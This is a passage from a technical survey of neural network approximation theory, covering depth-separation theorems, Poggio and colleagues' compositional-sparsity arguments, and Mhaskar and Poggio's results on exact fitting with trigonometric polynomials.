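That comparison concerns exact representation, and having many pieces does not by itself make a function hard to approximate. A piecewise linear function with a million pieces that follows the parabola $x^2$ from 0 to 1 stays within about 0.0001 of one with 50 pieces. The sawtooth is different because it goes all the way between 0 and 1 on every piece. Telgarsky takes $n = 2^\ell$ evenly spaced points at which the sawtooth is alternately 0 and 1, and counts how many of them a simpler function puts on the wrong side of 1/2.

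A function with $t$ linear pieces changes sides at most $2t-1$ times, so it divides the points into at most $2t$ runs and stays on one side throughout each run. The correct answers alternate within a run, so in any run of three or more points at least a third are wrong. Shorter runs contain at most $4t$ points altogether. The function therefore gets at least a fraction

$$\frac{n-4t}{3n}$$

of the points wrong. For $\ell = 20$ and a shallow network of 100,000 units, that is more than a fifth of the million points.

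The same kind of count gives a lower bound on the average distance between the network and the sawtooth. Between two neighbouring crossings of the height 1/2, the sawtooth forms a triangle with that line, and a function that stays on the wrong side of the line there has an integrated error of at least the triangle's area. With 100,000 units the mean absolute error is at least 0.10, while the constant function 1/2 achieves 0.25.

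A ReLU network with one input and $h$ hidden layers of $W$ units has at most $(2W)^h$ linear pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. To reach $2^{20}$ pieces, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 512 units per layer, while one with four needs at least 16. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the argument to every depth and any number of inputs. For each positive integer $j$, there is a ReLU network with $2j^3+8$ layers and $3j^3+12$ units in total that no ReLU network with at most $j$ layers and $2^j$ units in total can approximate to a mean absolute error below 1/64 on the unit cube. For $j = 20$, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and a network with at most 20 layers would need more than $2^{20}$ units, about a million, to get below that error.

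### What one more hidden layer can do

The sawtooth is used to compare very deep networks with much shallower ones. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) compared one hidden layer with two as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Their target function is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost only on the length of the input vector. It is a sum of thin shells around the origin, each with a plus or minus sign, and the number of shells is proportional to $d^2$.

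A network with two hidden layers can approximate such a function with width of order $d^{19/4}$. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the sum of these squares gives the squared length, and the second layer approximates a function of the squared length.

The proof that one hidden layer fails uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, each with a direction and a frequency. A single unit's output varies only along its weight vector, so all its waves lie on one line through the origin of frequency space, and a shallow network with $N$ units occupies $N$ such lines. Weighting the error by the input distribution thickens the lines into tubes. Far from the origin, the tubes cover about $Ne^{-d}$ of all directions, so with 100 inputs a billion tubes cover less than $10^{-34}$ of them. The waves of a radial function spread evenly over all directions. Eldan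 and Shamir chose the shells so that much of the function lies at high frequencies, where the tubes contain almost none of it.

Eldan and Shamir prove that any shallow network with fewer than about $e^{cd}$ units, for some constant $c > 0$, approximates their target function with a mean squared error above a fixed constant. The result holds for practically every activation function and for weights of any size. However, they designed the input distribution for the proof. Its density is the square of the Fourier transform of a ball, and it has heavy tails, so very large inputs are not especially rare.

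Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gave a much shorter proof with a more familiar distribution. The input is a pair of vectors $(x,x')$, each uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the target is

$$F(x,x') = \sin(\pi d^3\, x\cdot x').$$

Any function of $x\cdot x'$ splits into components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. A unit depends on $x$ and $x'$ only through their projections onto one direction each, and Daniely showed that its correlation with the component of degree $n$ is at most one over the square root of the number of independent wave patterns of that degree on the sphere. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100$ there are about 680 billion patterns, so the correlation is at most about 1/820,000. Daniely's target function, a sine of $x\cdot x'$, oscillates too fast for a polynomial of degree below $d^2$ to approximate well, so a fixed share of it lies in components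 of degree $d^2$ or higher. Unless its weights are huge, each unit accounts for only a tiny part of that share.

Daniely's lower bound requires the shallow network's weights to be at most $2^d$. Under that limit, the network needs a number of units that grows like $2^{c\,d\log d}$ for some constant $c > 0$. A network with two hidden layers reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with width $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$ and weights no larger than $2\pi d^3$. These results are for large $d$. If $d = 50$ coordinates per vector is large enough for his estimates to apply, his example requires more than $10^{17}$ shallow units, against fewer than $10^{14}$ in each layer of the deeper network. At $d = 30$, the shallow bound is only about 300,000, far below the size of the deep construction, so the two bounds show no gap.

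### The Gaussian separation of 2026

A more recent separation uses the standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, again compare one hidden layer with two, for the radial target

$$F(x) = \sin(4\pi\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|^2).$$

The proof follows Daniely's strategy with Hermite polynomials, the natural basis for functions of Gaussian inputs. The correlation between a radial function and a single unit is zero in odd degrees and at most $\sqrt{K_n}$ in each even degree $n$, where $K_n$ is the average of the $n$-th power of one coordinate of a random unit vector. Such a coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so its high powers are tiny, and $K_d$ is at most $2^{-d/2}$.

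For even $d$ above some threshold and any sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$, a shallow ReLU network needs a width of order at least

$$\frac{2^{d/4}}{(d+\log(1/\varepsilon))^2},$$

while two hidden layers need only order $d^{5/2}(d+\log(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon$. The same limit, a constant times $d+\log(1/\varepsilon)$, applies to the parameters of both networks. With 400 inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the constants ignored, the widths are about $10^{25}$ and $10^{11}$. With 100 inputs the shallow bound is only about 3,000.

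Bortolotto and colleagues verified all their theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol helped write the formal version. The researchers audited the Lean statements of the theorems, lemmas and corollaries, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses its intended meaning. The code contains no placeholders for missing proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

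### The lower bounds in Poggio and Mhaskar's review

Poggio and colleagues cite Telgarsky's result and Eldan and Shamir's, and add a theorem about functions $f_2(f_1(x))$, where $f_1$ has $d$ inputs, $f_2$ has one, and their derivatives up to the fourth satisfy certain conditions. The theorem gives a lower bound on the sup-norm error of shallow networks and an upper bound on that of matching deep networks, both for the worst function in this class.

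The proof of the lower bound divides the $N$ units into groups of $d-1$. For each group there is a direction perpendicular to all its weight vectors, and moving the input in that direction does not change the output of any unit in the group. With $g$ groups, one can choose $2^g$ points and give each a plus or minus sign so that every unit's signed values sum to zero. The target is a bump so narrow that it equals 1 at one of these points and 0 at the others. The signed sum of the errors is then 1 or $-1$, so the absolute error is at least $2^{-g}$ at one or more of the points.

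The theorem does not establish a gap between shallow and deep networks. Since $g$ is about $N/(d-1)$, the shallow error is at least of order $2^{-N/(d-1)}$, while the upper bound for deep networks is a constant times $N^{-4/d}$. With five inputs and 100 units, the first is about $3\times10^{-8}$ and the second, without its constant, about 0.025. The lower bound for shallow networks is far below the upper bound for deep ones, so shallow networks could be just as good, or better. The class is also flawed as printed, because it limits only the fourth derivative of $f_2$. It therefore contains arbitrarily steep functions, and no single upper bound can hold for all of them.

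The review also includes an older example, due to Chui, Li and Mhaskar, in which the target is a sum of $J$ spline wavelets, small localised waves made of cubic pieces. A shallow network cannot implement this sum with a number of sigmoidal units proportional to $J$, but a deep network whose activation is the square of the ReLU can do so with a number of units proportional to $J$. The proof only rules out linear growth in $J$ for the shallow network, which is far from showing an exponential cost. For the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, Poggio and colleagues refer only to a sketched proof of a lower bound.

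### The objection that the hard functions are artificial

Telgarsky's sawtooth has slope $2^{20}$ after 20 compositions. In the Gaussian example with 100 inputs, the squared length of the input usually lies within about 14 of 100, and the sine completes more than 500 waves over that range. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) point out in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* that many separations rest on such oscillating targets or on contrived distributions, whereas functions in machine learning are often smooth with limited fluctuations.

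Telgarsky showed that hard functions like his are rare. Once the number of points is large compared with a network's parameters and layers, the network gets at least a quarter of the points wrong on most random labellings, however its parameters are set. So a deep network can produce a rapidly alternating pattern, but only a small fraction of all possible patterns. The benefit of depth also depends on how a network's size is measured. The weights in the sawtooth network are only 2 and $-4$, but their effect multiplies from layer to layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a norm based on the size of the weights. The sawtooth's norm is at least $(2^\ell-1)2^\ell$ at every depth, so by this measure depth brings little or no benefit. For $\ell = 20$ this lower bound is about $10^{12}$.

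Dividing a steep function by its slope makes it gentle, but the accuracy then has to be finer by the same factor. When Safran and colleagues rescale the known target functions to have bounded slope on a domain of radius about 1, Eldan and Shamir's bound applies only at accuracies of order $d^{-5}$, and Daniely's only at order $d^{-3}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $d = 100$, these are about $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$. These results cannot show whether the difficulty comes from the number of inputs or from the fine accuracy.

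Daniely's result fills part of the gap in Mhaskar and Poggio's comparison. His target is compositional, since it consists of products, a sum and a one-input function. If the accuracy is a power of $1/d$, the general upper bound for shallow networks approximating Lipschitz functions also has the form $2^{c\,d\log d}$, with a different $c$. On this target, a shallow network with limited weights therefore needs roughly the exponential number of units that the upper bound allows.

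Other results concern functions that do not oscillate rapidly. An earlier one proves an exponential gap for a radial function that does not oscillate, but only at accuracies of order $d^{-7}$. Another considers a natural function, the maximum of $d$ numbers with uniform inputs, for which the shallow network needs to be only polynomially larger. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (Bresler and Nagaraj, 2020) studies classes of functions instead of single functions. For each number of layers, it defines a class that networks with fewer layers approximate at a strictly worse rate. The construction still relies on the ability of deep networks to oscillate rapidly with few units.

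Safran and colleagues construct a function on the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, with slope bounded by a constant, that a shallow network cannot approximate with root-mean-square error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponential in $d$. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the same function to any accuracy $\varepsilon$, even in the sup norm, with size and weights polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

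The target function encodes whether two binary strings both have a 1 at an odd number of positions. For 1101 and 1011 there are two such positions, so the answer is no. Circuit theorists had already proved that small shallow threshold networks cannot compute this correctly for every pair of strings. Safran and colleagues needed the stronger result that such networks also fail on average. They randomly rewrite each input in a way that preserves the answer, so a network that is right often enough could be used to build one that is right every time, contradicting the known result.

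This theorem requires neither a steep slope nor fine accuracy, but it still requires a special distribution, which concentrates near exponentially many separate points. Some such condition is necessary, because a shallow network of polynomial width can approximate every function with a bounded slope when inputs are uniform on the unit cube and the accuracy is fixed. Safran and colleagues cite a theorem of Hsu and others for this result.

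| Result | Depths compared | Inputs | Limit on the shallower network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | $j$ and $2j^3+8$ layers | uniform on the unit cube | none |
| Eldan and Shamir | 1 and 2 hidden layers | designed for the proof, heavy-tailed | none |
| Daniely | 1 and 2 hidden layers | uniform on a pair of spheres | $2^d$ |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | 1 and 2 hidden layers | standard Gaussian | less than exponential in $d$ |
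| Safran and colleagues | 1 and 2 hidden layers | near exponentially many points in the unit ball | exponential in $d$ |

According to Safran and colleagues, it is still a major open problem whether a larger-than-polynomial gap between one and two hidden layers persists on a bounded domain when the weights are unlimited.

### What a separation implies for an ordinary task

These proofs show that a somewhat wider shallow network cannot always replace a deep one, but they do not imply that each additional layer brings a similar gain. As *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) notes, a gap between constant and polynomial depth has no bearing on gaps between two constant depths. For networks with three or more hidden layers, proving such gaps would solve long-standing problems about threshold circuits that most experts consider very hard.

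A separation usually concerns only what a network can represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats this as a question that comes before training. Safran and colleagues report that, for some constructions, the property that rules out small shallow networks may also prevent a sufficiently deep network from learning the function. However, a separation from July 2026 covers training as well.

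To apply a separation to a particular task, one would have to show that the task's target has the property the proof depends on. Telgarsky's proof, for example, depends on how many times the target crosses a threshold. Suppose that along some straight line through the space of images, the correct answer for an image classifier switches between "cat" and "not cat" 100 times. A shallow ReLU network with $N$ units has at most $N+1$ linear pieces along any line, so it needs about 100 units to reproduce the switches, which is no obstacle in practice. The argument would show that the network needs a million units only if the answer switched about a million times along a single line.

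## Whether the functions met in practice are compositional

The rates for deep networks apply to target functions whose graph has few inputs at each node. Nobody can write down the function that maps a photograph to the label "cat", so nobody can check directly whether it has such a graph. The arguments that it does are indirect. The early ones come from images, language, the brain and physics, and a later one from the theory of computation.

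### Images, language and the brain

Poggio and colleagues called functions compositional with the everyday sense in mind, in which objects have parts and sentences consist of words, which consist of syllables. They also cite Ruderman's explanation that natural images have similar statistics at different scales because objects contain smaller clusters of similar surfaces, which are also objects. But they call it misleading to say that an image is compositional. Their theorems concern functions, and a function on images depends on the task as well as on the images. For example, a tree of two-input OR operations can compute whether any pixel in an image is white. If we instead label every possible image by tossing a coin, almost certainly no small graph produces the labels, even though the images are the same.

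In *Learning Functions*, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016) defined a class of algorithms that scale with image size and treat every position alike, and offered these requirements as a justification for deep convolutional networks. The requirements are reasons to want such an algorithm, but it may not be able to produce the correct answers to a task. *I-theory on depth vs width* (2015) contains a proof that shallow networks cannot recognise an object regardless of its position when there is clutter around it. Since shallow networks can approximate any continuous function, this result can only apply to exact computation or to a restricted kind of shallow network.

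Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, conjecture that each word in a text depends on only a few earlier ones. To complete "The red apple fell from the", a reader mainly needs "apple", "fell" and "from". Poggio and Fraser see a rough parallel in mathematical proofs, where each statement follows from a few established facts. The relevant words change from sentence to sentence, so choosing them depends on the whole text. A graph with few inputs per node can still choose them, for example by scoring 1,000 words and finding the highest score with 999 two-way comparisons. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but language doesn't have the fixed local windows of a convolutional network.

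Poggio and colleagues favoured an explanation based on the brain's wiring. The visual cortex works in stages, and no single cell could combine signals from all the cells needed to cover an image, as a unit in a shallow network does. The brain therefore has to use local steps at several levels. They hypothesised that local algorithms solve enough of the problems that mattered in evolution, and that the problems people care about reflect the same wiring. This would explain compositional structure in tasks where the target is a human judgement, such as labelling photographs, but not in protein folding, where deep networks have also succeeded.

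### The argument from physics

Physical interactions are mostly local. Suppose we divide a metal rod into 1,000 cells, and each cell's next temperature depends only on its current temperature and those of its two neighbours. After 100 steps, the temperature of a cell far from the ends depends on 201 starting temperatures, but the calculation for the whole rod is a graph of 100,000 nodes with at most three inputs each.

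In a related argument from 2016, the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark described data as arising through a chain of stages, each depending only on the one before, which a network can undo one at a time. Poggio and colleagues reply that a single stage may involve all of its variables at once, so their own theorems can't support this claim.

They also point out that the argument from locality lacks two theorems, one showing when physical laws stay local at coarser scales and another connecting local processes in the world with questions about pictures of it. Local rules also exclude very little. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid responds only to its neighbours, yet the game can run any computer program, though not necessarily efficiently. Poggio and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the arguments from physics and neuroscience were not yet rigorous.

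### Efficient computation implies compositional sparsity

The later argument relies on computability rather than on physics or the brain. Poggio claimed in *How Deep Sparse Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2023), and later with Fraser, that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. *Position* includes a proof for functions on bits.

A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from polynomially many constituent functions, each with at most a constant number of inputs. Both definitions apply to families of functions, such as "does this image contain a car?" for images of every size.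 They exclude no single function with a fixed $d$, since any finite number counts as a constant.

The proof turns the machine's run into a circuit, using a table with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell. The machine's head moves at most one cell per step, so each entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, and a fixed number of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it. A run of $T$ steps gives about $T^2$ entries, and so on the order of $T^2$ gates, but another construction needs only on the order of $T\log T$. If $T$ is polynomial in the input length, so is the number of gates. Any gate with more than two inputs can be split into a tree of two-input gates, so an AND of twelve bits becomes eleven ANDs in four levels. The circuit has no loops, so it is a directed acyclic graph with at most two inputs per node.

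A circuit of polynomial size can still be large. A small image with 784 eight-bit pixels has 6,272 input bits. If a machine takes $n^2$ steps on $n$ bits, the circuit for such an image has about a billion gates, ignoring constants.

### The parity of eight bits

The parity of eight bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Four XOR gates combine the bits in pairs, two more combine those results, and a last one gives the parity. The gates form the binary tree of the standard eight-variable example. For the input 10110100, the first level gives 1, 0, 1, 0, the second gives 1, 1, and the third gives 0, which is correct because the input has four 1s.

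With only AND, OR and NOT gates, each XOR takes four gates: an OR, two ANDs and a NOT. The circuit for eight bits then has 28 gates, and the circuit for $d$ bits has $4(d-1)$, while a table of all the answers would have $2^d$ rows. In a ReLU network, two units can compute each XOR, since $|a-b|$ equals the XOR of bits $a$ and $b$. The network for eight bits then has 14 units in three hidden layers.

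Parity is therefore compositionally sparse, but it doesn't need depth. Poggio and colleagues state that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one. They relate this to Håstad's theorem that small circuits of constant depth cannot even approximate parity. That theorem concerns AND, OR and NOT gates, which cannot add. A ReLU unit can add up all its inputs, and with $s = x_1 + \dots + x_8$ the sum

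$$\max(0,s) - 2\max(0,s-1) + 2\max(0,s-2) - \dots - 2\max(0,s-7)$$

is 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when $s$ is odd. A shallow network with eight units thus computes the parity exactly, with six fewer units than the deep network.

### From bits to real numbers

The circuit proof concerns strings of bits, whereas the approximation rates concern smooth functions of real numbers. Poggio and Fraser also state their theorem for Lipschitz functions of real numbers. Poggio and Xu wrote the memo *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) to restate the claims formally, and they concede in its abstract that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise".

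A further note, Poggio (October 2025), *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, fixes the precision in advance, with $p$ bits for each input and $q$ bits for each output. Its author line also lists the language model GPT-5. A function counts as efficiently computable if a machine can compute its value to within $2^{-q}$ in a number of steps polynomial in $p+q$. For every $p$ and $q$, such a function has a circuit of polynomial size with at most three inputs per gate. A small network can replace each gate. For example, $\max(0, a+b-1)$ is the AND of two bits $a$ and $b$. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, rounding the inputs adds at most $L\,2^{-p}$ to the error. With $L = 1$ and ten bits for each input and output, the total error is at most 0.002.

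This guarantee is stronger in one respect than the rates for smooth functions, because the size of the network grows polynomially in the number of bits of accuracy instead of as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. But the network takes bits as its input, so for a function of eight numbers at ten bits each, something else has to convert the numbers into 80 bits. That conversion is not continuous. In binary, 0.5 is 0.1000000000 and the ten-bit number just below it is 0.0111111111, so a change of about 0.001 flips all ten digits. No network with continuous units can compute those digits exactly for every input.

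*Position* reaches its conclusion about real-valued functions by combining the circuit theorem with the rates for deep networks. This step has a gap, because the rates require constituent functions that are smooth, or at least Lipschitz with moderate constants, and the circuit theorem provides only gates. The AND unit above can double an error in its inputs, so after 100 levels of such units, the bound from good propagation of error is about $10^{30}$ times the error at a single node. The circuit avoids this error growth only because its values are exactly 0 or 1.

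Poggio and colleagues noted in 2017 that a deep network can carry out the steps for evaluating any polynomial, so any function can be approximated by a composition of functions of few variables. They conceded that this kind of compositionality does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks.

### What the theorem excludes

The theorem excludes nearly all functions. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, since each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can have either answer. Circuits with 8,000 two-input gates can compute fewer than $2^{240{,}000}$ of them. The functions that practical programs compute are therefore a tiny fraction of all functions.

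However, every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. This includes adding eight numbers, but also a cipher with a secret key, which no efficient method can learn from examples if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Position* accepts this limit and points to subclasses that are easier to learn. The functions computed by shallow networks of moderate size are also compositionally sparse, so the property cannot identify the targets for which depth helps.

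Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, argues that the theory applies to all artificial intelligence because AI runs on digital computers. Models that predict badly also run on digital computers, so this argument cannot explain why others succeed. Poggio is more cautious about the brain, where emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may take exponential resources to compute. The theorem would not apply to them in that case, so it is an open question whether every task of predicting human responses satisfies the theorem's premise.

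Poggio and Fraser also state the converse, that a computable function which is compositionally sparse is efficiently computable. This requires an efficient algorithm that produces the graph for each $d$, a condition called uniformity. For example, take a list of questions, numbered by $d$, that a computer can answer, but only in time exponential in $d$. Let $f_d(x)$ equal $x_1$ if the answer to question $d$ is yes, and 0 otherwise. Each $f_d$ needs only one node with one input, yet no polynomial-time algorithm computes the whole family. The October 2025 note mentions uniformity but treats it as inessential to the main claim.

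*A Perspective* also predicts that in the feed-forward blocks of transformers, the networks behind current language models, the number of weights that matter in each row or column depends on the number of inputs $k$ of the constituent functions and not on the width of the block. Poggio cites evidence that some language models keep their performance after losing up to 99% of their weights. In a matrix with 4,000 columns, that would leave about 40 weights per row. The prediction requires that this number stay near 40 in a matrix with 8,000 columns, which a single pruning result cannot show. If the number grew with width, that would not refute the theorem, which only guarantees that some sparse network exists. Poggio notes that training often needs dense networks to find the sparse solution.

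### One function, many expressions

Compositionality belongs to an expression and not to a function, as the formula for the constant 2 from Mhaskar and Poggio showed. To see why that formula equals 2, write $t = x+1$ and $r = \sqrt{3-2x-x^2}$, so that $r^2 = 4 - t^2$. The formula is then $t\cosh(\log u)$ with $u = (2+r)/t$. Since $1/u = (2-r)/t$,

$$t\cosh(\log u) = \frac{t}{2}\Big(u + \frac{1}{u}\Big) = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{t} = 2.$$

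A network that outputs 2 needs no hidden units, but one that followed the formula would need nodes for a square root, a division, a logarithm and a hyperbolic cosine. At $x = 1$ the square root is taken at 0, where its slope is infinite, so good propagation of error fails.

Their second example is less artificial:

$$\cos^4 x = \big((\cos x)^2\big)^2 = \big(\cos^2 x\big)^2 = \tfrac14\big(1+\cos 2x\big)^2.$$

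Mhaskar and Poggio read the first expression as a chain of three functions and the other two as chains of two. The two shorter chains have the same graph but different constituent functions, so the graph doesn't determine the constituents. They therefore treat a target as a set of constituent functions on a graph instead of as a single function.

Having many expressions for a function is harmless for approximation, because one good expression is enough. Poggio and Fraser make this point and add that the network should match one of the sparse expressions. They consider finding the graph of such an expression perhaps the main challenge in machine learning. *Position* leaves open which decomposition a trained network would end up with.

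*Position* also discusses two rival explanations that make more specific assumptions about the target. The manifold hypothesis is that real inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The multi-index model assumes that the output depends only on a few weighted sums of the inputs. With two such sums and 784 pixels, an image could change in 782 independent directions without changing the output. Measurements can therefore count against these hypotheses, and *Position* cites evidence that real data often depart from the smooth surfaces that the manifold hypothesis usually assumes. Efficient computability is much harder to test this way, because any finite set of examples is consistent with some efficiently computable function.

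## Mhaskar and Poggio's theorems on exact fitting: shallow networks

The approximation rates describe how large a network must be to come close to its target. They do not involve training examples, so they cannot explain why a network with more parameters than examples can fit every label, noise included, and still predict well. Mhaskar and Poggio addressed this in 2018 by asking how much over-parametrisation a given set of training inputs requires before some network has both zero training error and a small generalisation error in the sup norm. They answered the question first for shallow networks and then extended the answer to deep ones.

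Mhaskar and Poggio's aims became more modest between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, a memo from February 2018, they wrote that they "explain" the apparent absence of over-fitting when each unit evaluates a trigonometric polynomial. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, they "analyze" it instead, and only for regression with periodic activation functions. They add in the final text that the paper does not seek to "explain" over-fitting. In the memo's abstract, they also claimed that noise in the training labels is "no longer an insurmountable lower bound" on the generalisation error. The theorems do not support this claim, and the published abstract omits it.

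### Networks made of waves

A trigonometric polynomial is a weighted sum of waves. In one variable, a polynomial of degree below $n$ combines a constant with $\cos kx$ and $\sin kx$ for $k = 1,\dots,n-1$, so it has $2n-1$ coefficients. In $d$ variables, the waves are $\cos(k\cdot x)$ and $\sin(k\cdot x)$, where $k$ is a vector of $d$ integers with length less than $n$, and the number of coefficients grows like $n^d$. Each wave is a unit in a shallow network whose activation function is the cosine. Its weights are the entries of $k$, and a bias can turn the cosine into a sine. Since the weights are fixed, fitting such a network only means choosing its output coefficients.

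Practical networks rarely use cosines, but Mhaskar and Poggio chose them because the theory of trigonometric approximation is the "role model" for other kinds of approximation, including approximation by neural networks. The choice also restricts the targets less than it might seem, because the substitution $x_i = \cos\theta_i$ turns a function on the cube, with every input between $-1$ and 1, into a periodic function of angles. For example, $|x|$ becomes $|\cos\theta|$. The same substitution turns ordinary polynomials into trigonometric polynomials of the same degree.

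To move to another activation function $\varphi$, they replace each wave by a combination of shifted copies of $\varphi$. Suppose $\varphi$ is even and repeats every $2\pi$, and its first Fourier coefficient $\hat\varphi(1)$ is not zero. With $P$ evenly spaced shifts $t_j = 2\pi j/P$,

$$\cos u \approx \frac{1}{P\,\hat\varphi(1)}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\cos(t_j)\,\varphi(u - t_j).$$

The sum cancels every frequency in $\varphi$ except 1, $-1$ and those that differ from either by a multiple of $P$. These additional frequencies are high, and smooth functions contain very little of them. For $\varphi(t) = e^{\cos t}$, eight shifts reproduce the cosine to within 0.000003. Setting $u = k\cdot x$ turns each term into an ordinary unit with weights $k$ and bias $-t_j$.

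Proposition 2.1 of the paper bounds the error of the converted network. It is at most a constant times

$$E_{n/2}(f) + n^{d/2}\,E_P(\varphi)\,\max|f| ,$$

where $E_{n/2}(f)$ is the smallest sup-norm distance between the target $f$ and any trigonometric polynomial of degree below $n/2$, and $E_P(\varphi)$ is the corresponding distance for the activation function, with a degree proportional to $P$. The ReLU is not periodic, but $\max(0,t+1) - 2\max(0,t) + \max(0,t-1)$ is a tent that vanishes outside the interval from $-1$ to 1, and one can repeat the tent every $2\pi$. Mhaskar and Poggio treat a smoothed ReLU as an example. Smoothness matters because of the factor $n^{d/2}$. With $n = 10$ and $d = 10$ it equals 100,000, so an accuracy of 0.01 requires $E_P(\varphi)$ to be about $10^{-7}$. For the tent, with its sharp corners, this error falls only like $1/P$, so each wave would need on the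 order of ten million shifts.

### Why the polynomial of lowest degree fails

Exact fitting by polynomials is much older than neural networks. For any $M$ data points with distinct real inputs, exactly one ordinary polynomial of degree at most $M-1$ passes through all of them. *A Taste of Erdös on Interpolation* (Lubinsky, 1999) recounts Carl Runge's 1901 finding that this polynomial can be far from the sampled function between the points. If we sample $1/(c^2+x^2)$ with $c = 1/5$ at equally spaced points between $-1$ and $1$, the largest error grows geometrically with the number of points, even though the function is smooth and the samples have no noise.

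Georg Faber proved in 1914 that no choice of interpolation points avoids Runge's problem altogether. As Erdélyi and Vértesi state in *Paul Erdős (1913–1996)* (1998), for any system of points fixed in advance, there is a continuous function whose interpolating polynomials become arbitrarily large as the number of points increases.

Both results depend on the Lebesgue constant, the largest value that the interpolating polynomial can reach when every label lies between $-1$ and 1. It is also the factor by which the polynomial can amplify noise in the labels. It is about 30 for 11 equally spaced points and about 11,000 for 21. Faber and Sergei Bernstein showed that it is at least $\frac{1}{12}\log M$ for every choice of $M$ points, so it grows without bound as $M$ increases. Chebyshev points, the cosines of evenly spaced angles, come close to the smallest possible value, which is about $\frac{2}{\pi}\log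 M$ plus a constant. That gives roughly 5 for a thousand points and 10 for a million.

Extra degree stops it. Lipót Fejér proved in 1916 that polynomials of degree at most $2M-1$ can pass through $M$ Chebyshev points and still converge to every continuous function as $M$ grows. Bernstein later reduced the degree to $(1+\epsilon)M$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. Szabados, in *Discrete linear interpolatory operators*, attributes the earlier failures to the strict limit on the degree, and describes how the limit matters. For a method that uses polynomials of degree $m$, the amplification factor is at least a constant times

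$$\log\frac{M}{m-M+2}.$$

This grows like $\log M$ when $m = M$, but it stays near $\log 10$ when the degree is 10% larger than the number of points, however many points there are.

Erdös (1943), in *On Some Convergence Properties of the Interpolation Polynomials*, found how much extra degree is required for other arrangements of points. For equally spaced points, any degree above $\frac{\pi}{2}M$ by a fixed percentage is enough, and the factor $\pi/2$ is the best possible. More generally, if the points are cosines of angles and the smallest difference between neighbouring angles is $\eta$, a degree slightly above $\pi/\eta$ is enough. A wave of frequency $k$ changes sign every $\pi/k$, so $\pi/\eta$ is the frequency at which a wave can go up at one point and down at the next.

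Erdös also stated that an arrangement allows a degree of $(1+\epsilon)M$ if and only if its angles are nowhere denser than the Chebyshev ones and its smallest gap is at least a fixed fraction of $1/M$. He gave no proof, remarking only that a modification of another proof would do. Erdős, Kroó and Szabados (1989) could not reconstruct that modification and published a long proof of their own 46 years later, in *On Convergent Interpolatory Polynomials*.

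On the circle, Szabados's survey contains a method with explicit constants. It takes $3n$ evenly spaced angles and produces a trigonometric polynomial of degree $2n-1$ that passes through every label. Its amplification factor is $5/3$, and its error on noiseless labels is at most $8/3$ times the best possible error at degree $n$. With 120 examples, the polynomial has degree 79 and 159 coefficients, a third more than there are examples. If the labels carry noise of at most $\nu$, the sup-norm error is at most

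$$\tfrac{8}{3}E_n(f) + \tfrac{5}{3}\nu .$$

So in one variable, with evenly spaced inputs, a mildly over-parametrised model can fit noisy labels exactly without much harm, and this requires no knowledge of the target beyond the labels. Theorem 3.1 extends this kind of guarantee to any number of variables and any set of distinct inputs.

### Theorem 3.1, step by step

The training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are points on the $d$-dimensional torus, meaning that each of their $d$ coordinates is an angle. Mhaskar and Poggio measure the distance between two points by the largest difference in any coordinate, going the shorter way around the circle. The minimal separation $\eta$ is the smallest distance between two distinct training inputs. Let $\nu$ be the largest absolute noise in any label $y_j$. Mhaskar and Poggio assume nothing about the noise except its size. Let $E$ stand for $E_{n/2}(f)$. The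 theorem states that there are constants $B$ and $c$ such that, whenever

$$n \ge \frac{B}{\eta},$$

some trigonometric polynomial $T$ of degree below $n$ satisfies $T(x_j) = y_j$ for every example and

$$\max_x |f(x) - T(x)| \le c\,(\nu + E).$$

The proof starts with a good approximation that ignores the labels. Write $\hat f(k)$ for the Fourier coefficients of the target, which are its averages against the waves $e^{ik\cdot x}$, and choose a smooth function $h$ that equals 1 up to 1/2 and falls to 0 at 1. The filtered sum

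$$\sigma_n(f)(x) = \sum_k h\!\left(\frac{|k|}{n}\right)\hat f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}$$

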